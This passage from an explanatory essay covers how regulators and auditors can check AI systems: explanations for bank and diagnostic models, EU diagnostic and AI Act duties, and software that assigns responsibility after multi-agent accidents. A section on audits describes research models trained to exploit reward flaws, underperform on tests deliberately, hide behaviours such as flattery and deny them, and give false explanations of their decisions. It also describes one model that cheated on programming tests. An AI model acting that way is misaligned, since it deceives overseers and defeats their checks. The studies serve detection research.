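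This argument is convincing for explanations that the provider selects, but the claim that they become useless goes slightly too far. Even if no explanation is uniquely correct, some are plainly false. If changing the variable that a bank cites never changes a decision, the examiner has learned something about both the bank and the model. Bordt and colleagues accept that she can run such consistency checks and that her own tests may resemble explanation methods. They insist only that she design and run those tests herself.

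An auditor who also had the source code and training data could look for gaps in the data, retrain the model with other settings and produce her own explanations, if she had the time and money. She still could not show that the provider's preferred explanation was the wrong one among several plausible ones.

The remaining option is to require a model that people can read directly. Bordt and colleagues think much of their criticism probably doesn't apply to such models, but they call for research to confirm this and warn that a strict requirement could impede innovation. The provider could also still choose among readable models, because several may fit the data about equally well while using different variables. But the auditor could see which variables the chosen model uses.

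### Diagnostic software in the European Union

The liver program would fall under the EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, which covers tests on samples taken from the body. Plass and colleagues explain that a manufacturer who wants to sell such a product must provide evidence of its scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance.

Scientific validity means a proven link between the program's output and the patient's condition. For a program that measures something doctors already use, such as the Ki-67 index, the manufacturer can cite existing studies and then show that the program measures it correctly. For the liver program, the manufacturer could cite research linking swollen liver cells to steatohepatitis, but would also have to show that the program's diagnosis depends on those cells. The auditor could ask for slides edited to show the swollen cells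 at normal size, to check whether the program still diagnosed steatohepatitis.

A program that discovers a new sign of disease has no such research behind it. Plass and colleagues would therefore require independent validation studies for the colorectal cancer program described earlier. They also argue that nobody can demonstrate the scientific validity of a black box, because the manufacturer has to explain why the program works in general. Their own remedy weakens this claim. The studies would show that a feature correlates with survival, and a similar study could show that the program's raw score correlates with survival without anyone knowing what the score reflects. Knowing the feature still helps, because researchers can test it without the program.

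Analytical performance is the program's ability to produce the right output reliably across its intended use. The test slides must therefore cover the relevant patients and stages of disease, differences in fixation, staining, scanner type and image compression, and defects such as air bubbles and blurred areas. Plass and colleagues want explanation methods to help detect shortcuts at this stage. They also ask for a record of where the training data came from, how good it is and who labelled it. An auditor may find this record more useful than a heatmap, because if every training slide came from one laboratory, she knows to test the program on slides from others.

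During the evaluation of clinical performance, medical experts use the program in clinical studies, which include a check of whether its interface supports their decisions under real conditions. Plass and colleagues recommend an interface that shows the medical factors behind an output, gives details of the program's validation on request, and does not slow the pathologist down. A program that counts nuclei perfectly might still do harm because pathologists stop looking at the slides. The auditor needs to know the causability of the program's explanations for its users only at this stage, and she could ask for a trial with the three arms described earlier.

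### Whom the AI Act entitles to an explanation

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most of its duties on providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the Act to a system that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care. A software company is the provider, and a hospital would be the deployer. The user is a coordinator who decides which patients to move when the beds run out, and the decision affects the patients.

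For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, four articles matter most here:

| Article | Who has the duty | Who should benefit | What the article requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately |
| 14 | Provider | The people overseeing the system | A design that lets them oversee it effectively and understand what its inputs and outputs mean for the task |
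| 26 | Deployer | Overseers and affected people | Competent, trained overseers with the authority to act, and notice to people when the system is involved in decisions about them |
| 86 | Deployer | A person affected by a decision | On request, a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |

Article 13 comes close to the idea of causability because it concerns whether someone can interpret an output and act on it. But Hummel and colleagues note that the Act sets no technical requirements based on the needs of end users such as the coordinator. The Act also specifies no level of understanding that users must reach. European standards bodies are working out more detailed requirements. For some systems, the provider may certify its own compliance, although Bordt and colleagues would trust the provider least to make that judgment. Other systems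 need an assessment by an independent organisation.

Article 86 creates the situation they warned about, because a bank that refuses a loan must explain the decision to an applicant who may want to challenge it. The article covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, made with systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. Critical infrastructure is also on the list, but Article 86 exempts it. The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a regulated product, so a patient could not use it to demand an explanation of the liver program's diagnosis.

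Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk duties began to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and begin on 2 August 2027 for regulated products such as diagnostic software. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whether a bank has to meet the duties in December 2026 depends on that postponement. Under either timetable, the duties do not yet apply to the liver program, but the diagnostics regulation does.

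### Audits of language models with planted faults

Researchers can test auditors by giving them a model with a known fault and seeing whether they find it. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how training rewarded its answers. Three teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams and one model are too few to tell whether the three succeeded because of explanations of the model's internal activity, other methods or skill. The researchers also cannot repeat the exercise with people who now know the answer. *AuditBench* also describes an exercise by Taylor and colleagues with models that deliberately did badly on tests. Auditors who could see only the outputs failed to identify these models.

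To get more data, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. The audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

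| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool uses | Successful audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| A second AI has the model continue many pieces of raw text | Outputs | 58.0% |
| A second AI has the model write many messages as if it were the user | Outputs | 53.2% |
| A second AI supplies the openings of many answers for the model to finish | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Internal activity | 22.3% |

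Tools that use internal activity sometimes helped. The five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the researchers had planted the behaviour with fictional documents and used the milder of two kinds of training against confession. With the stronger kind, the tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. For a model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which labels patterns in the network's activity and pointed the agent towards AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the tools that use only outputs.

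Evidence did not always lead to a correct verdict. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that merely matched the tests. The autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is hard to think of the right hypothesis, even though checking one is easy. An accurate explanation can still have little causability for an auditor who does not know how to interpret it.

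The success rate does not show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model, because all 56 models had a planted fault and the agent had ten guesses.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) examine a problem that can make internal tools look better than they are. If a model would reveal its rule when asked in the right way, a tool may succeed only because it prompts a better question. They therefore trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten items of information, such as its price and colour, using hidden rules. Some models explained their true rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule based on other items. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

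When the models gave true explanations of their decisions, asking for those explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that estimate how strongly each item affects the decision improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing inside the network brought no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these tools mostly show which items the model has read, while the auditor needs to know which ones it used.

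They also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information the tool provides about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already has from the new case, the earlier decisions and the model's own explanation. If a truthful explanation already contains everything relevant to that decision, I is zero and no tool can help. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). This limit applies to an ideal auditor, but a real one might still gain from a tool that only repeats what she has overlooked.

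An auditor does not know in advance whether a model's explanation is truthful, though she can test it by changing the items it cites.

The way researchers plant a fault can also affect the result. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that some of the *Pando* models had lost general abilities and wrote unnaturally. They retrained 80 of them with the same rules, using a gentler method. The logit lens, an internal tool that translates a network's intermediate activity into words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Some of the tool's poor results may therefore reflect damaged test models.

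Wang and colleagues also planted biases in medical models, one of which diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women. They measured the bias by comparing the model's answers on case descriptions with and without the detail that triggered it. An auditor who suspects such a bias can make the same comparison without access to the network. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether the gains measured on planted faults carry over to faults that arise on their own.

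### Assigning responsibility after an accident

After an accident, the auditor has one event to explain, and the fault may lie in what several AI agents did together. Suppose a warehouse robot receives orders to speed up from two planning agents, and either order alone is enough to make it hit a worker. Under the usual legal test, an order caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. By that test, neither order caused the accident, because the other would have been enough.

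Lawyers have a better test for such cases, called NESS. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm. Each order formed a sufficient set with the worker's position and the robot's compliance, and was necessary to that set, so both orders count as causes.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, turn this reasoning into software. The agents sign every message they send each other and cite the messages they are responding to, and the system seals the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The software discards orders that never took effect. It then looks for the smallest set of actions that would have had to be different to avert the harm, and reruns the events to check. An agent's degree of responsibility is

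ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| is the number of actions in that set and |W| is the number of other actions held fixed for the test. In Du and Chen's scenarios W is always empty. Averting the warehouse accident would require changing both orders, so each planner gets 1/2. These degrees are not shares and need not add up to 1.

Causing harm is different from being at fault, so the verdict follows the four elements of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. Three of Du and Chen's simulated accidents show why they keep breach and causation apart:

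| What happened | Causation | Breach of duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent skipped a required review, but its order never took effect | None by this agent | This agent |
| A supervisor failed to send a required stop order, and a robot kept moving as instructed | The supervisor and the agent that gave the instruction, 1 each | Only the supervisor |
| One agent introduced an error and others passed it on faithfully | Every agent in the chain, 1 each | Only the agent that introduced the error |

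A report that names a single culprit cannot fully express any of these verdicts. Du and Chen compared their software with language models used as judges. In 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused, the software assigned no blame. The language models named a culprit every time, although the instructions explicitly allowed them to answer "none".

People's judgments of causes may also depend on which participant attracts attention. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people rated the acting part of an AI system as more of a cause than the language model behind it. Du and Chen tested whether automated methods have a similar bias by filling the record with ineffective orders from an innocent agent. No method, including their own software and the language-model judges, assigned more blame to that agent, however many orders they added.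 The judges' mistakes must have come from something else, such as the difficulty of expressing shared or absent blame. But agents can be conspicuous in other ways. One that sent a single alarming message just before the collision might attract more suspicion.

Du and Chen's software identified the responsible agents exactly in the simulated accidents, but the correct answers came from the same definition of responsibility that the software applies. The result therefore shows that the program works as designed, but not whether a court would agree with the definition. The verdicts also depend on the duties registered beforehand. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, the findings of fault changed in 69.8% of incidents. When the software had only a written log that it could not rerun, it identified the responsible agent in 41% of cases, no better than the language-model judges,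 which were right in 41% to 51%.

The method also traces causes only as far as the agents' messages. It can establish that a planner's order to speed up caused the collision, but not what in the planner's model led to that order. That may be enough for an insurer, but an auditor deciding whether the warehouse may switch the planner back on would also have to test how it responds to other workers in other positions.
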